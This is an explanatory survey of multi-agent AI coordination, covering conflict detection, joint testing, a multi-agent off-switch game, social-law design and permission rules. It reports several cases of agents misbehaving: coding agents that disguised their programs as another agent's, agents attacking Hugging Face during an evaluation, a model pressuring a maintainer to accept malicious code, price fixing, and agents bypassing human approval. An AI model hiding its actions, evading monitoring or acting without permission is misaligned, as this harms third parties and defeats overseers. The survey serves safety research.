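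Comparing ranges can miss a conflict when measurements affect each other. One team may want a server to respond within 50 milliseconds while another wants it to cost under €200 a month. The ranges don't contradict each other, but there may be no way to achieve both. Li and colleagues handle such cases by trial. If a deployment misses a target, a second language model identifies the failed request and the programs that likely caused the failure, and the system tries a different combination. The system treats repeated failure under different combinations as evidence against accepting a request.

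Li and colleagues tested this on ten simulated cases, with a catalogue of 17 programs. With versions of Qwen 72B as the models, adding the diagnosis step led to 50% more cases meeting every target and about a third fewer deployment attempts. Repeated failure is still weak evidence of incompatibility, because one or more programs can be chosen from the catalogue in 131,071 ways and a few attempts cover almost none of them.

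*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes two other methods that try to supply the missing knowledge beforehand. PACIFISTA profiles programs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and estimates how severe their conflicts would be. GRAPHICA learns from a graph of programs, settings and measurements, and predicts which programs will cause a conflict and what type it will be.

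### Detection after deployment

Other conflicts appear only once the agents are running. Wadud and colleagues give a set of rules for classifying them, which relies on records of who may change each setting, which measurements each setting affects and who is responsible for each measurement:

1. When a measurement misses its target, look up which setting changed recently and which program changed it.
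2. If that program alone is responsible for the measurement, there is no conflict, because it harmed only its own result.
3. Otherwise, check whether the records link the setting to the measurement. If they do, the conflict is direct when some program both controls the setting and is responsible for the measurement, and indirect when none does.
4. If the records contain no such link, the conflict is implicit when nobody has yet worked out what the setting affects. When its effects are on record and don't include this measurement, the rules find no conflict.

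The rules are easy to audit but slow to run on a large network. Wadud and colleagues calculate that a million log entries could require about 100 million comparisons, too many for a controller that must respond within a second. They trained neural networks to do the same sorting, and in a simulation based on Dublin's mobile network these were 3.2 times faster, with near-perfect accuracy. But the study also used the rules to label conflicts, so the high accuracy may mainly show that the networks learned to reproduce the rules, including any mistakes.

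One likely mistake is blaming the wrong change. As Wadud and colleagues point out, a small adjustment to transmit power may not cause failed connections until some seconds later, when another program may already have changed something else. A surge in traffic can also push a measurement past its target when no program is at fault.

Logs in a shared codebase may also be unreliable because agents may hide what they have done. Some of Anthropic's coding agents disguised their programs as another agent's, so a log that used the names they gave would have attributed the programs to the wrong agent. The platform needs to record each change under an identity it has verified itself.

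### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

Developers usually test an agent alone. If it does its job safely, they may expect it to do the same among others that have passed the same test. Fang and colleagues prove that separate tests can't justify this expectation. They write the next state of a network that two programs control as a sum:

next state = f₀ + f_A + f_B + f_AB + noise

Here f₀ is the outcome with both programs on default settings, f_A and f_B are the effects of each program alone, and f_AB is the extra effect of running them together. This last term is zero whenever either program is on its default setting. Separate tests always leave one program on its default setting, so they contain no information about f_AB, no matter how much data they collect.

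Suppose two agents each add 10% to a server's load when running alone. Together they might add 20%, or each might respond to the slower server by repeating its requests, slowing it further until it fails. Testing each agent alone would give the same results in either case.

Fang and colleagues simulated a conflict between two programs that manage a mobile network. One decides which base station each phone uses, and the other sets the stations' power. Each keeps total power within a limit when it runs alone. When both run, the first can steer phones towards one station, the second raises the power there to serve them, and the total goes over the limit.

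Their system, ZODIAC, uses data from separate runs to search for conditions in which two programs are likely to clash. In the power-limit simulation, 78% of the 20 conditions it ranked as most dangerous produced a conflict when the programs ran together, compared with 7.5% for random search. The ranking is useful for deciding which joint tests to run first, but it can't replace them. Fang and colleagues' guarantee assumes a limit on the size of f_AB, and data from separate runs can't show whether that assumption is true.

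### Safety properties in groups

Agents that are safe individually can also be unsafe as a group. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes hackers who divided a spying campaign into tasks that each looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring missed the pattern at first because no single task revealed the campaign's purpose. Anderson also describes a group of OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Some of them gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue. The group may have made its members behave worse, but they may also have been worse to begin with, since agents that were already cheating were probably the most likely to find the others.

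An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people intervene in what it does or switch it off. In the standard formal model, an agent can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. An agent that is unsure whether its action would be good does best to wait, because the human will probably approve a good action and stop a bad one. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that two agents that would each prefer to wait when alone can both act without permission when together.

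In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm. Each can launch its campaign without permission, ask the marketing manager or scrap the campaign. The manager knows what each campaign is worth but sometimes chooses badly. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, but is quite uncertain about both. Each cell below gives agent 1's expected value, then agent 2's.

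| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 is effectively alone and prefers to ask, because it expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching. If agent 2 asks, agent 1 prefers to launch, because it expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from asking. Agent 2 can predict this, and against a launch it expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from asking. Both therefore launch without permission, although each expects a better result if both ask. An agent that asks lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent believes would lose money, and launching prevents this.

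These agents have the same goal, because both receive whatever the firm earns. They disagree only about which campaign is better, so nobody comparing their declared purposes would find a conflict.

The example depends on a narrow margin, because each agent prefers to ask by only 0.01 when alone, and a slightly more confident agent would have failed the individual test too. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that corrigibility carries over from individual agents to the group when the value of their combined actions is exactly the sum of the actions' separate values. Independent projects may come close to meeting this condition, but a shared budget violates it.

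An earlier version of the paper has an example with wider margins, in which two countries' AI systems respond to the same cyber threat. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act without waiting. A system that waits while the other acts gets 2, so each will act if it expects the other to.

Few developers test for such effects. Anderson found that the safety reports AI companies publish with new models contain almost no multi-agent evaluations, apart from a simulated vending business and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

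### A procedure for joint testing

*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to run joint tests as controlled experiments. In one simulation, agents compete for cheap computing time and can pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue. The researchers vary the fee and measure how often a few agents capture the cheap supply. The environment follows fixed rules, and the researchers choose in advance how to measure group failure and change only one feature of the interaction at a time. Failures recurred across repeated trials in many of the paper's scenarios, and telling the agents to behave fairly often did not prevent them.

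Together with the detection methods from mobile networks, this suggests the following procedure:

1. *Compare the declarations.* Look for resources that several agents need and for completion criteria that can't all be met. If the purposes are plainly incompatible, refer them to whoever has authority over the agents. Anthropic's three coding agents would never have got past this step.
2. *Run each agent alone* in an isolated copy of the setting. Record what it achieves and which resources it uses, so that there is something to compare the joint runs with.
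3. *Run the agents together*, first in pairs and then as a whole group. If they won't know about one another in real use, don't tell them in the test.
4. *Measure from outside.* Check every principal's completion criteria separately, and look for damage to other people's work. Don't rely on the agents' own reports.
5. *Change one thing at a time*, such as the capacity of a shared resource, the number of agents, their starting times, the models they run on or whether they can exchange messages. Repeat each version many times.
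6. *Search for bad conditions.* Include heavy loads, past incidents and any conditions that a method like ZODIAC ranks as dangerous.
7. *Try other arrangements when agents collide.* Give them separate folders or time slots, or ask whether their principals would accept a different method. If some arrangement lets every agent finish, the agents were only interfering, and that arrangement could become a rule. If none does, treat the purposes as incompatible for now and record what was tried.
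8. *Keep monitoring after deployment*, and test again whenever an agent's model, tools or purpose changes.

The test copy must be isolated from real systems. Anderson describes a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code.

The choice of measure also matters. When Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a computer game, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of code changes that often clashed, and few made it into the final version. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got far more of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while also doing substantial work on shared files. A tester who counted only accepted changes would have concluded that all three newer models could share a codebase.

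### What joint tests cannot reveal

Even a large number of tests can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 30% chance of never appearing in 120 runs, the number that Anthropic used for each model. If the agents then run together a thousand times a day, that failure will happen about ten times a day. Even 120 runs without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 2.5%, assuming the tests resemble real use.

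Testing every group is also impossible. Twenty agents form 190 pairs and more than a million groups, and each group might behave differently under different loads. Testing every pair is often feasible, but it will miss a conflict that arises only with three agents, as at the overbooked base station, where any two of the 40% guarantees fit within capacity but three did not.

The agents in a test may also differ from those in real use. Anthropic's test agents were all Claude models with similar instructions, and Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more. That variety might prevent some collisions, such as 18 agents choosing the same branch name, but it could cause others when agents follow different conventions.

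Joint tests detect only the failures that someone chose to measure. A test for whether agents obstruct one another would pass agents that fix prices together, as Anthropic's agents did in a simulated market. Agents that declare a false purpose are also hard to catch, because they may act as declared until the test is over.

In an open setting, the operator may not know which agents will take part, and may be unable to test them. It can test its own agents against stand-ins for unknown agents, including careless and hostile ones, but some conflicts will first appear in real use.

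## Choosing constraints that leave every agent able to do its job

When joint tests reveal an arrangement that lets every agent finish, someone still has to turn it into a rule. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) developed much of the theory for doing so. One of its examples was a Stanford project to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. A single programmer could in principle dictate every robot's moves, but no one person would control all the robots, and adding a robot would mean reprogramming the rest. The robots could instead move freely and resolve conflicts as they arose, by negotiating or by asking a central controller. But in a busy building they might have to negotiate at every step, or the controller might receive more requests than it could handle.

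Social laws lie between these two extremes. If every robot keeps to the right, no two robots meet head-on and none has to negotiate, but each still chooses its own route.

### What makes a law useful

Formally, a social law is a set of pairs:

L = {(a₁, φ₁), (a₂, φ₂), …}

Each a is an action, and the φ beside it is the condition under which the law forbids that action. The law permits everything else. In a codebase, one pair might be "edit this file" and "another agent has locked it". Because the condition describes a state, an action can be lawful at one moment and unlawful the next.

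To judge a law, the designer lists the *focal states*, which are the situations an agent may need to reach. A law is *useful* if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan guaranteed to reach any other focal state, whatever lawful actions the other agents take. A law against all movement would prevent every collision, but it would not be useful because no robot could reach another focal state.

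A law removes some of an agent's options, but it also makes the other agents more predictable. Without traffic rules, a driver can't tell whether turning left at a junction will cause a crash. Stricter rules let the driver predict more of what other drivers will do, but leave fewer routes to choose from. The designer has to find rules that give each agent enough freedom to reach its own goals without letting it block anyone else's.

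Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, distinguish *liveness goals*, which an agent must be able to achieve, from *safety goals*, such as avoiding collisions, which must hold at all times. Under their definition, a useful law must secure both.

Sometimes the law must treat agents differently. Suppose two agents must each pick one of two lanes and will crash if they pick the same one. A ban that applies to both doesn't help, because closing one lane sends them both into the other. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) suggests giving each agent its own ban in such cases, much as traffic lights stop one road while the other moves.

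### Robots on a grid

Shoham and Tennenholtz tested the idea on an n-by-n grid, which could represent the aisles of a warehouse. At each tick, each of m robots moves to a neighbouring square or stays put, and two robots collide if they are on the same square. A move takes one tick, or c ticks (c > 1) if the robot is starting from rest. Robots receive target squares at unpredictable times and only have to pass through them. In the examples below, n is 100, so the grid has 10,000 squares.

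**The snake rule** suits robots that can't sense one another. Every robot must keep moving along one fixed loop, which winds back and forth down the grid, returns up the right-hand column, and visits each square once. All the robots advance together, so the gaps between them never change and they can't collide. The number of steps to a target grows in proportion to n². On the example grid, a robot whose target is one square behind it must take 9,999 steps. The rule also leaves the robot's programmer with no decisions to make.

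**The coarse-grid rule** requires robots to detect others on adjacent squares. It also assumes that m grows no faster than the square root of n, which for the example grid suggests about 10 robots. The designer lays a coarser grid over the original, with blocks 2m squares wide. Ten robots would have 25 blocks, each 20 squares by 20. A robot then travels as follows:

1. It moves between blocks along one-way streets, whose directions alternate from one street to the next. It may turn only a small fixed number of times, k.
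2. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority.
3. The robot enters its target's block at a fixed corner and moves along the lowest inner row. It stops at the end of the row, or earlier if it finds another robot in front of it, and waits for 2n + ckm ticks so that the other robots can reach their own targets.
4. It crosses the block to the opposite corner in exactly 4m − 2 steps, choosing a path through its target, and leaves by a fixed route.

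If a robot alone on the grid would need t steps to reach its target, this rule gets it there in t + 2n + o(n) ticks. The t is the journey and the 2n comes from the wait. The o(n) term covers delays that become negligible compared with n as the grid grows. These include giving way at junctions and crossing the block, both of which depend on m.

For a target 100 steps away, the main terms give 100 + 200 = 300 ticks, three times as long as the robot would take alone. Short trips are slowed the most relative to their length, and a target 10 steps away takes about 210 ticks, 21 times the solo time. On a grid this small the other delays still matter, since crossing the block can take 4 × 10 − 2 = 38 steps. With n = 10,000 and 100 robots, the crossing takes at most 398 steps, while the wait is more than 20,000 ticks.

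Waiting uses time but no energy, because a waiting robot can switch off its engine. If robots can restart easily, the designer can drop the wait, and a trip then takes about ct ticks. With c = 1.5, the 100-step journey takes about 150 ticks. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that building robots that accelerate quickly may help more than giving them a sophisticated way to communicate.

**The loop rule** allows more robots, as long as there are fewer than n. Each robot travels from one corner of the grid to the opposite corner by any shortest path it likes, then returns in single file along the edges. Every step on a shortest path goes up or left and takes the robot one step further from its starting corner. Robots that set out at different times are therefore always at different distances from that corner, so they can never be on the same square.

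| Rule | Robots on a 100 × 100 grid | Sensing | Time to a target 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | Up to one per square | None | Up to 9,999 ticks |
| Coarse grid | About 10 | Adjacent squares | About 300 ticks, plus smaller delays |
| Coarse grid without the wait, c = 1.5 | About 10 | Adjacent squares | About 150 ticks |
| Loop | Up to 99 | None | Up to about 400 ticks |

The loop rule is far faster than the snake rule and needs no more sensing. But if a robot has several targets, one lap may not pass through all of them.

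Shoham and Tennenholtz devised these rules by hand for a grid without obstacles. A follow-up paper, *determination of social laws*, extends the approach to any network of paths that stays connected when any one junction is removed, and considers how a computer could generate the rules.

### Why finding a law is hard

Finding a useful law is *NP-complete* in general, meaning that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. For example, if an agent has 10 states and three actions in each, a law can forbid or permit each of the 30 state-action pairs, which gives about a billion possible laws.

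Shoham and Tennenholtz prove the result by translating 3-SAT, a well-known hard puzzle, into a search for a law. In 3-SAT, the solver must set yes-or-no variables so that every clause in a list holds. A clause might be "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". In the translated version, an agent has to pass through one state for each clause. It can get past the state for the example clause by taking the action "x is true", but only if the law forbids the action "x is false". A law that lets the agent through every state must therefore choose consistently between true and false, and those choices solve the puzzle. A fast method for finding laws would thus also solve 3-SAT quickly.

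The problem becomes tractable if the agents are simple enough. One set of conditions starts by requiring that few transitions can change any given state, relative to the total number of states. Three more conditions must also hold:

- The number of focal states stays below a fixed limit.
- Between any two focal states, the agent has a lawful plan that always passes through the same sequence of states.
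- It also has a lawful plan that is very short compared with the number of states.

If the designer drops any of these three without adding another restriction, the problem is NP-complete again.

Modular agents are another easy case. A robot's state might consist of its location, its orientation and the position of its arm, and a law may affect only some of these parts. A law about closing windows, for instance, doesn't affect where the robot can drive. A computer can find a useful law quickly if there are few parts, each with few settings, and only a handful of laws affect any one part.

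More expressive laws need not be harder to find. *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) lets the conditions refer to what groups of agents can bring about, and finding a law remains NP-complete. Some richer problems are much harder, and Shi and Naumov cite complexity results beyond exponential time.

These results matter less than they may seem to, because a designer computes a law once, whereas agents plan all the time. A week of computing may be acceptable for a warehouse whose layout lasts for years. People can also find good laws without an exhaustive search, as they could see that keeping to one side of the road would work without simulating every journey. But if agents join every hour with new tools and new jobs, the law may be out of date before the search ends.

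### Choosing between useful laws

A setting may have many useful laws, and some restrict the agents more than necessary. Shi and Naumov describe three factories that discharge the same pollutant into a river. Each must discharge once every three days, and the fish die if all three do so on the same day. One law gives each factory its own day and bans it from discharging on the other two, for a total of six bans. Another bans factory A on day 1, factory B on day 2 and factory C on day 3. These three bans also keep the fish alive and leave each factory two days to choose from.

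The law with three bans is *minimal*, because lifting any one ban would let all three factories discharge on the same day. A minimal law leaves the agents more room to adapt when their jobs change. There may be several minimal laws, so the designer may need another criterion to choose between them.

Shi and Naumov call a law useful if it prevents the bad outcome, which is a weaker sense of the word than in the earlier papers. Banning every discharge would count as useful, even though the factories could no longer operate. A designer who uses their method has to check separately that each agent can still do its job.

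They also consider a law that only bans factory A from discharging on day 1. The fish can still die on day 2 or 3, but either B or C can prevent this alone by discharging on day 1. The factories are free to negotiate a better schedule, and if the talks fail, B or C can still save the fish. This law gives the factories more flexibility but doesn't guarantee that the fish survive, so it makes sense only if B and C can be relied on to act.

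Fewer bans can mean more complicated rules. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz show this with robots on a circular track of n stations, where each robot can see whether the two stations on either side of it are occupied. The plainest law says "always move clockwise". It is useful, but a robot on a 12-station track needs 11 moves to reach the station just behind it. Their minimal law has two parts:

- A robot may not stay still if there is another robot on the station immediately behind it.
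- A robot may move backwards only if the two stations behind it are free.

Under this law, a robot with a clear track behind it can reach the previous station in one move. The designer can't relax the law further without adding a restriction elsewhere. For example, if a robot could reverse when another was two stations behind, the two might meet at the station between them.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz measure *simplicity* by how many kinds of situation an agent has to tell apart in order to obey. Under the clockwise law there is only one kind, because the same action is right everywhere. Under the minimal law there are three, so a robot with a faulty sensor may break it without knowing. Similarly, a rule that lets drivers overtake on a country road when nothing is coming works by day but is risky at night for a driver with weak headlights. A complete ban is stricter, but drivers can follow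 it in the dark.

No law for the circular track is both minimal and simple in Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's sense, but they prove that a variant of the loop rule for the square grid has both properties.

Even improving a known law can be difficult. Deciding whether a single ban can be removed without making the law useless is NP-hard. The problem becomes easy if each agent only has to follow a fixed plan, because an algorithm can then go through the plans step by step and forbid only the actions that would disrupt another agent's plan. For one-off interactions, Shi and Naumov's method quickly finds a law whose number of bans is at most the smallest possible number multiplied by the number of agents. With three factories, that is at most three times the minimum. They also prove that no fast method is likely to improve much on this guarantee.

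Relaxing a law may break plans that used to work. For example, an agent that leaves temporary files in a shared folder may depend on a rule that nobody else deletes anything there. Without that rule, every agent might still be able to do its job, but this one would need a new plan. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz define a more cautious kind of minimal law for such cases, which the designer may relax only in ways that keep existing successful plans working.

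Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2012), in *Conservative Social Laws*, would choose the law that changes current practice least, because people are more likely to accept it. Counting the transitions that a law removes can overstate the change. For example, suppose an administrator lends a laptop to a director or to one of three teachers, who can pass it among themselves. Barring the administrator from lending it directly to one particular teacher removes a transition, but it changes nothing important if all that matters is whether the laptop is with the administrator, the director or the teachers. They therefore consider merging equivalent situations before counting.

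### Comparing laws under uncertainty

The definition of a useful law requires certainty, which is rare in real settings because wheels slip, networks drop messages and language models make mistakes. Fernandez and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with two numbers.

The *guaranteed utility*, E, is the total reward an agent can expect from its best plan under the law if every other agent does nothing. Despite the name, nobody guarantees it, because the other agents will in fact act. The *robustness level*, α, is the least share of E that any agent still gets when all of them obey the law and follow the best plans they would have made alone. Each agent can then count on at least α × E, without having to predict what the others will do. To calculate α, the designer:

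1. works out each agent's best solo plans and its value of E;
2. finds the lowest reward, F, that each agent could get if every agent follows one of its best solo plans, in the combination that is worst for that agent;
3. divides F by E for each agent and takes the smallest result.

In the two-by-two grid, where a blue and a red agent must swap corners, "does nothing" can't mean standing still, because red would then occupy blue's destination. In their experiments on larger versions of the grid, Fernandez and colleagues avoid this problem by starting the agents outside and letting them drop in. With that setup, and ignoring the discount for later rewards, each agent's E is 1. Without a law, two of the four combinations of shortest routes end in a crash, so F is 0. The clockwise rule leaves each agent with one route. E stays at 1, F rises to 1, and α is 1.

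The experiments also show when a law is unnecessary. If two agents travel in opposite directions along separate lanes and never slip, each has only one best route, and α is already 1. Laws help most when agents have several equally good plans, because nobody can tell which plan an agent will choose.

A stricter law often raises α and lowers E, so the designer has to compare their product. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two rules for its delivery robots. The strict rule limits them to a slow walking pace and makes them stop at every door. The loose rule only requires them to keep right. The numbers here are invented:

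| Rule | E (deliveries a day if alone) | α | α × E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 0.95 | 57 |
| Loose | 100 | 0.70 | 70 |

The strict rule is more robust, but the loose one ensures more deliveries. The strict rule would be better if the corridors became so crowded that the loose rule's α fell below 0.57 while the strict rule's figures stayed the same. A hospital would choose the wrong rule on quiet days if it considered only α, and on busy days if it considered only E.

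Fernandez and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested a law that made agents always move slowly. Slow moves never slipped, but each counted twice as much against an agent as a fast one. When fast moves carried no risk of slipping either, the law did only harm. When fast moves slipped 20% or 40% of the time, the law helped agents that passed each other in opposite lanes. For agents swapping corners under the clockwise rule, it helped on small grids but did harm on larger ones, where the added burden of moving slowly over a long journey outweighed the benefit. Without the clockwise rule, moving slowly did not stop agents from choosing clashing routes, so the law only made their results worse. The researchers suggest that a rule to slow down only when another agent is near might do better.

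A single value of α × E can also hide disagreement between the agents. A hospital robot with long routes loses more from a speed limit than one that serves a single ward, so their owners may want different laws. Fernandez and colleagues leave it to the designer to balance fairness against total benefit.

### Where the assumptions may fail

All these guarantees assume that every agent obeys. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) describes this as a basic assumption of the field since Shoham and Tennenholtz, and calls the need to relax it urgent. A single failure can cause harm. If a robot under the snake rule stops, whether through disobedience or a flat battery, the robot behind will run into it because the robots can't sense each other. Designing laws that agents have reason to obey, or that tolerate some rule-breaking, is a separate problem.

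Each method also requires information about the agents' goals, though not always in the same detail. A useful law covers every target on the designer's list, so it doesn't depend on which one a robot has today. In a warehouse, that list is all the squares, but nobody can write a complete list for language-model agents, which can take on almost any office task. The α method requires more detail, namely a numerical reward for every agent. Declarations of purpose help with both methods, but if an agent declares a false goal, the designer will calculate the wrong α.

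Designers can rely less on goals by writing laws about resources. A law such as "Edit only files in your own folder" can protect agents whose jobs the designer doesn't know about. But it may prevent an agent from finishing a job that involves someone else's folder, so designers still need to test it against the declared goals.

The designer must also be able to predict accurately what happens when agents act. The grid rules assume that all the robots move in step, and if one ran slightly slow, the robot behind would gradually catch up with it. In a codebase, nobody can list all the states, and the effect of two agents acting together may be unknown until they do.

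Joint tests can partly make up for the lack of a model. Running an agent alone gives an estimate of E, and running it with the others shows how much of E remains. If an agent closes 50 support tickets a day alone and averages 40 when running with the others, α is at most about 0.8. It could be lower, because α describes the worst combination of plans, which the tests may not have included. The agents may also be following plans that aren't their best. Fernandez and colleagues point out that a designer can allow for nearly optimal plans by widening the set of actions in the second step of the calculation, which can only lower α.

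### Why no law can reconcile incompatible purposes

Better models and perfect obedience would make social laws more reliable, but they would not have helped Anthropic's three coding agents, which had to convert one backend entirely to Rust, Go and TypeScript respectively. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's definition is enough to prove that no law could have been useful to all three:

1. Suppose a useful law exists. The Rust agent then has a lawful plan that ends with the whole backend in Rust, whatever lawful actions the others take.
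2. The Go agent likewise has a lawful plan that ends with the whole backend in Go.
3. Let both agents follow these plans. Both plans are lawful, so each must succeed against the other.
4. The whole backend would then be in Rust and also in Go, which is impossible. So no useful law exists.

The proof doesn't depend on how clever the agents are, how well anyone enforces the law, or how long the designer searches for it.

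The reverse also holds if each agent has one fixed goal. Suppose some joint plan meets every goal safely. A law that allows each agent only its part of that plan is then useful, provided the law can treat agents differently and each agent can observe enough to follow its part. In this model, a useful law exists exactly when the purposes are compatible. A law built this way might be as rigid as the snake rule, but the designer can start from it and remove restrictions.

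The test is harder to pass when each agent may receive any of several goals, because the law has to work for every combination. If two agents might each need the only test server for the same whole afternoon, no law can be useful for the full list of goals, even if the two have never needed it on the same day. The designer can take that job off the list, buy another server or accept a law that works on most days.

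The result can also depend on a single word in the completion criteria. Under Shoham and Tennenholtz's definition, an agent only has to reach its goal, not stay there. A timetable could satisfy all three principals if each wanted the backend to run in their language for a day, perhaps to measure its speed, but not if each wanted the change to be permanent.

A rule that only the Rust agent may edit the backend would end the conflict, but it would not be a useful law. E would be zero for the Go and TypeScript agents, so α × E would be zero for any α. The rule "whoever starts first keeps the backend" would do the same to two of the agents, though it is harder to tell in advance which two. Either rule may be reasonable, but it determines whose job goes undone, so someone with authority over all three principals should adopt it knowingly.

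The principals can also change what they ask for. If the backend consisted of nine separate services, a law could give each agent three to convert. The agents would not interfere with one another, so α would be 1, but it would not reflect that each agent was now doing a third of its original job. A principal who mainly wanted the three slowest services to run faster might be satisfied, but one who wanted a single language throughout, so that one team could maintain everything, would have a backend in three languages.

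## Stating exactly which actions are permitted

Once a designer has found a useful law, the agents and the people who check on them have to agree on what it allows. Ordinary language often leaves this unclear, especially when several agents act at once and the harm one agent does depends on what the others do.

### Two senses of permission

Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, imagines a city where a large factory is about to open on a river. A small factory upstream can already discharge up to 60 grams of a pollutant a day, and the fish die if the two factories together discharge more than 100 grams. The city tells the large factory that it may discharge any amount as long as the fish survive. This could mean either of two things:

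- The factory may discharge any amount that *admits* of the fish surviving, meaning that they could survive if the other factory held back. The limit is 100 grams, because the other factory might discharge nothing.
- The factory may discharge any amount that *ensures* the fish survive, whatever the other factory does. The limit is 100 − 60 = 40 grams.

The large factory may lawfully discharge 70 grams in the first sense but not in the second. If the small factory discharges its full 60 grams on the same day, the total is 130 grams and the fish die, even though the large factory has obeyed the rule in the first sense. The second sense protects the fish but may waste capacity, since the small factory might rarely discharge more than 10 grams. If the small factory accepted a binding limit of 30 grams, the large one could safely discharge 70. An exact rule must therefore state what it assumes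 about the other agents.

The two senses coincide when there is only one agent and its actions have predictable results, so a company that has only written rules for single programs may never have had to choose between them.

Permissions can also be strong or weak. A *strong* permission covers every action of some kind, such as every discharge that ensures survival. A *weak* permission means only that at least one action of that kind is permitted. If a contract requires the factory to discharge at least 30 grams, the factory lacks strong permission to ensure survival, because discharging 20 grams would be safe but would break the contract. It still has weak permission, because it can discharge 35 grams, which is safe and meets the contract. If the contract required at least 50 grams, no permitted amount would ensure survival, though some would leave it possible.

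Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of permission, and Shi proves that none of them can be defined using the other three. A planner usually has to check for weak permission to ensure, because it needs at least one lawful way to do its job whatever happens. A useful social law gives an agent a similar guarantee, but only if the other agents act lawfully.

None of the four kinds forbids anything by itself. "Every amount up to 40 grams is permitted" doesn't settle whether 50 grams is. The city has to add that larger amounts are forbidden, or adopt a general rule that whatever it hasn't permitted is forbidden.

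### Rules on actions, states and sequences

The simplest rules, such as "this agent may not send email", concern single actions. Ordinary access control works this way. It checks only the agent's identity and the type of action requested.

Other rules concern states. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One can spend $45,000 or nothing, and the other can spend $60,000 or nothing. Each purchase is within its agent's limit, but together they come to $105,000. The rule that the total must never exceed $100,000 is an *invariant*, a statement that has to be true in every state. Neither agent can check it alone, because each sees only its own spending. In Sterling's design, the agents propose purchases to a coordinating program that sees the whole budget and rejects any purchase that would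 break the invariant.

A third group of rules concerns sequences. An agent that reads a confidential database may be doing its job, and so may an agent that emails someone outside the company. An agent that does the first and then the second may be leaking data. If access control allows both actions, it allows them in any order. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that many of the violations companies care about are sequences like this one. They write each policy as a function:

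π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent, P is the steps it has taken so far, s is its proposed next step, and Σ is a record shared by all the company's agents. The result is the probability that s would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision.

One of their policies deals with leaks. Each piece of data has a sensitivity level. If the proposed step sends something outside the company, the policy scores it by dividing the highest level the agent has accessed by the top of the scale. An agent that has read a file at level 4 out of 5 scores 0.8 when it tries to send an external email. The same email would score 0 if the agent hadn't yet read anything sensitive. The company chooses the scores at which the system pauses the agent or blocks the step.

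The shared record matters when a violation is spread over several agents. Suppose a bank must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a deal, then asks a trading agent for help. The reply may contain trading information that the advisory agent should not hold alongside the deal data. Each agent has used only its own permissions, so the bank has to look at what both agents did to find the violation.

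Rules on sequences can often be turned into rules on states. The system doesn't have to reread the whole path at every step if it keeps a short record of facts such as the highest sensitivity level so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps taken. Once this record is part of the state, a social law can express the policy on leaks by forbidding an action in certain states. But someone has to know in advance which parts of the history will matter.

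Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores from several policies into the probability that the step violates at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

If ten policies each return 0.05, then v = 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. A step could therefore be blocked even if every policy gives it a low score. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so it counts a feature of an email twice if two policies react to it. The framework is conceptual, with no experiments. Kyvvu, a company with which two of the three authors are affiliated, is building a system based on it, but the system's scores are still severity ratings that nobody has calibrated against actual violations.

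### Deontic and temporal logic

Logicians have developed languages for writing such rules so that a computer can reason about them. *Deontic logic* deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright started its modern development in 1951. The standard version takes obligation as basic and defines permission from it:

Pφ ↔ ¬O¬φ

In words, "φ is permitted if and only if it is not obligatory that φ be false." For example, an agent may edit a file exactly when no rule requires it to leave the file unedited.

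This definition has some odd consequences. If an agent may read a log, it follows that the agent may also "read the log or delete it", because reading the log makes that statement true. This is known as Ross's paradox. In everyday speech, people take "you may read the log or delete it" to mean that both are allowed, but that doesn't follow in the standard logic.

Strong permission, under which permitting an action permits every way of doing it, avoids Ross's paradox. But it also means that an agent permitted to send emails may send one that contains customers' passwords. People who write rules for agents can avoid many of these problems by permitting one action at a time, stating its conditions and never joining two actions with "or".

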